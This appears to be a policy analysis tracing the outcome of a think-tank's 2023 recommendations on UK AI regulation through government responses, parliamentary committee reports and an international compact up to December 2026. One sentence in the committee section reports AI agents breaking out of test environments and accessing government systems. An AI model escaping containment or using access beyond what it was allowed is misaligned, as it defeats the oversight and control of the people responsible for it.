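The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received 409 written responses and analysed 359 of them after removing duplicates, blanks and spam. Of these, 209 came through an online survey and 150 by email. Businesses, trade unions and trade associations sent the most, followed by individuals, then research groups, universities and think tanks.

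The centre is not on the published list of respondents, but DSIT named only those who used the survey and agreed to be named. The centre wrote a free-standing document, which it probably emailed. Officials analysed emailed responses individually, including 84 that did not follow the consultation's questions, so the centre's absence from the list does not show that they ignored its submission. No decision can be traced to the submission either, because DSIT summarised opinions by theme without saying who held them.

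Glenster was in a minority on the duty to have due regard. Over half of those who answered thought it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, though nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources and skills. About a third wanted further, targeted legislation, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators. Glenster wanted to put duties on companies instead of regulators, a view DSIT attributed to only "a couple" of respondents, by which it meant two. Because the consultation had asked an open question about alternatives, respondents who didn't raise the idea did not necessarily oppose it.

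Her other criticisms had more support. Over half of respondents thought people lacked adequate ways to contest AI decisions or get redress. They pointed to the cost of going to court and the difficulty of finding out that AI had caused the harm. Many wanted the principles to mention human rights and human flourishing. But a majority thought the five principles would cover AI's risks if regulators implemented them effectively, and half thought DSIT had struck the right balance between innovation and risk.

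These proportions are a poor guide to public opinion because people chose whether to respond and which questions to answer, and many in the creative industries sent identical or very similar responses about copyright. Two wordings of question 1, with different meanings, had also circulated during the consultation, and DSIT used both to report the result. In its main summary it reported that most respondents thought disclosing the use of AI would "improve" transparency, but in an annex that most thought disclosure would "adequately ensure" it.

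### What the government decided

DSIT argued that voluntary principles offered "critical adaptability" while it was still setting up the framework. It still expected to introduce the duty later, but said it would first evaluate whether one was necessary. To help it decide, it asked 14 regulators to publish updates by 30 April 2024 on their plans for AI, the risks in their sectors and whether they had the right skills. The updates would give outsiders some of the information Glenster wanted, although she had wanted central government to be able to compel regulators to plan their enforcement.

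The white paper had promised regulators initial guidance within six months, but DSIT took more than ten, publishing it alongside its consultation response. Glenster had warned that harmful systems would be in use before the government finished testing its voluntary scheme, and the delay made that more likely.

DSIT declined to add human rights, democracy or sustainability to the principles, saying that regulators already had to follow laws that protected aspects of them. This answered only part of Glenster's complaint, because she had also wanted the framework to make human oversight and public benefit overall goals, and a regulator can obey every existing law without pursuing either. DSIT was also relying on existing laws even though most respondents thought they offered inadequate routes to redress.

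The government conceded more on resources. It announced £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools for AI, instead of the shared team of experts it had suggested in the white paper. An equal split among the 14 regulators would give each about £714,000, but DSIT had yet to work out how to distribute the money. DSIT had also recruited a team to monitor AI risks across the economy, and it promised to review gaps in regulators' powers. Glenster and the Bristol academics had complained that nobody had mapped those gaps. DSIT's own AI staff had grown from around 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of that year, and most of them would have joined after the white paper came out.

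DSIT made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments. Under the standard, a public body publishes information about how and why it uses an algorithmic tool to make decisions. This was the closest the government came to the centre's recommendation on transparency, but it was government policy rather than law. It did not apply to private companies, and DSIT planned to extend it to the wider public sector only "over time", so police forces and councils were not covered at first. A person also cannot learn from a description of a tool why it produced a particular decision about them.

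DSIT planned to set a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI, and to consult on making it mandatory for those supplying the public sector. The standard could have kept badly managed products out of public services, but it would not have stopped a dominant supplier from raising its prices, which was Glenster's main worry about public bodies as customers.

DSIT changed its position most on foundation models, which the centre's submission had not covered. In March 2023 it had thought it too early for specific action on them. By February 2024 it argued that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models had the least clear legal responsibilities and might need binding rules on risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data.

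It illustrated the problem with another invented case. An accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd buys recruitment software from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model's training data was biased, and the software turns down a clearly suitable applicant. She could sue the accountancy firm for discrimination, but equality law makes it difficult to hold anyone further up the chain responsible, even if they were better placed to prevent the harm. Glenster's scheme would have put duties on developers too, but she wanted to cover every organisation that developed or used AI, whereas DSIT had only a small number of developers in mind.

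### A promised law and looser rules on automated decisions

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. But the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

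The duty to have due regard does not appear to have become law either. Rough describes the government as relying on non-legislative measures in the absence of a new regulatory framework. The main exception is the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used that power by October 2026. Even if Labour had passed the law it promised, that law would have applied to a few developers and left the five principles voluntary for everyone else.

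In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations for expanding the use of AI in Britain, the government committed to setting out its approach to AI regulation. The firm Handley Gill pointed out in written evidence to Parliament that neither the plan nor the response mentioned human rights. In December 2025 a minister told MPs that the government wanted to "balance growth and safety", according to the record of the debate in Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). The minister described a proposed AI growth lab, where businesses could test products under modified rules while regulators watched closely. The centre had wanted more rules for companies, but the lab would relax some rules, though only for supervised trials.

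The same minister cited almost £500 million for a "sovereign AI unit" to help build AI in Britain. Glenster feared dependence on foreign companies, which more British suppliers might reduce. The money does not guarantee public bodies access to AI or better terms when they buy it.

Parliament changed the law on decisions taken entirely by computer. In 2023, organisations could make such decisions only on limited grounds if the decisions had legal or similarly significant effects on someone. DSIT considered these rules confusing, and the Conservative government had a bill before Parliament to loosen them. That bill fell when the election was called, but Labour made a similar change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows these decisions on wider grounds, with stricter limits where they rely on sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about the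 decisions and let them respond, ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

The change gives employers more freedom to make hiring decisions using software alone, but a rejected applicant can ask for a person to get involved, which Glenster's scheme did not offer. Employers still do not have to publish a risk assessment, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has little more evidence than before.

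### Two committees call for legislation

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, challenged the government's reliance on existing law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, it described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". It said that many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinated their work, and that some people would be harmed without being able to get redress. Its examples included software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and facial recognition in public places without people's consent. The committee had held ten hearings and received more than 70 pieces of written evidence.

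The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It shared the centre's view that voluntary principles were not enough. But Glenster would have kept the existing regulators in charge and set no threshold for her requirements, while the committee wanted rules that depended on the level of risk. The committee also objected that powerful developers could pass legal liability on to the organisations that used their systems, which often had fewer resources and were less able to spot the risks.

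The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the campaign group Privacy International complained that the deadline for a response had passed "with no commitments". It and other organisations wrote to the prime minister about the failure to regulate.

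A second committee concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable models. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of these models. AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

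The committee identified ten gaps, several of which resemble the centre's complaints in 2023. Developers did not have to report serious incidents or provide evidence that a model was safe before releasing it, and the government lacked powers to halt a model's use. The committee's conclusion about frontier models was much the same as Glenster's claim that nothing in the framework could suppress harmful AI, although that claim was too sweeping for AI in general.

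One of the committee's proposals was a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This resembles safety by design, because it would put responsibility on companies rather than regulators. But the duty would fall on developers, so it would not necessarily make an employer examine how its recruitment software affected applicants.

Ministers already had a bill that might be used for some new rules, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October the committee had announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the AI protections proposed under the bill. Business Quarter reported that the bill provides ways to introduce further requirements, but that Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged it does not fully address the wider problems of AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported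 that the government was also struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### International agreement before a national law

On 30 November 2026, Burnham set out the government's position to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree common principles first. The UK will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. Burnham accepted that governments might have to begin introducing safeguards sooner.

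The immediate concern was that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute reported evidence that this was speeding up development. The government answered in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that humans "must always retain control over AI systems".

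The compact would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. Glenster had complained in 2023 that the five principles mentioned neither human oversight nor human benefit as an overall goal. Both are now part of the government's international plans, though there is no evidence that the centre influenced this. Burnham was mainly worried about people losing control of very advanced systems, while Glenster was writing about public services, fundamental rights and the power of technology companies.

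Her warning against "outsourcing legal accountability" to an international framework applies to the compact, because an agreement between governments would give a rejected job applicant nothing to rely on in a British court unless Parliament made it law.

The case for starting with an international agreement is stronger for frontier models. Companies in the United States and China develop most of them, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out. The UK could still set conditions for selling those models in Britain, but would have little control over how companies train them abroad. This is no reason to wait for the G20 before regulating how British employers use recruitment software.

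### The outcome of each recommendation

It is hard to tell from the centre's later work whether it changed its position. The Trades Union Congress's draft employment law was narrower than the centre's scheme, but the centre only helped to administer that project, so the draft is not evidence that the centre had given up its broader ideas.

In the table below, "partly adopted" means that the government did, or formally promised to do, some of what the centre recommended, whether or not the submission influenced that decision. Recommendations 1, 5 and 8 overlap, so the government's refusal to make the principles binding counts against all three.

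| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear and mandatory principles | Not adopted | The government kept the principles voluntary in 2024, and even the weaker duty on regulators does not appear to have become law |
| 2. Transparency and explainability standards | Partly adopted | Central departments must publish information about their algorithmic tools, and people have safeguards against fully automated decisions; companies have no general duty to explain their AI systems |
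| 3. Published risk assessments | Not adopted | Organisations have no general duty to publish them, and the public has no right to challenge them before a regulator |
| 4. Human-centric principles | Not adopted | The government declined to add human rights in 2024; human oversight and beneficial uses appear only in its plans for an international agreement |
| 5. Mandatory safety by design | Not adopted | MPs proposed a duty on developers to prevent harm in November 2026, but it is not law |
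| 6. Central functions with clear mandates and resources | Partly adopted | The government set up a central risk team and announced £10 million for regulators, but no single body coordinates AI regulation |
| 7. Monitoring that includes civil society and academic evidence | Partly adopted | The government promised in 2024 to consult both groups, but did not give researchers the legal power to obtain information from companies |
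| 8. Specific principles, mandatory in law, with safety by design | Not adopted | The UK has no dedicated AI law, and the government wants international agreement first |
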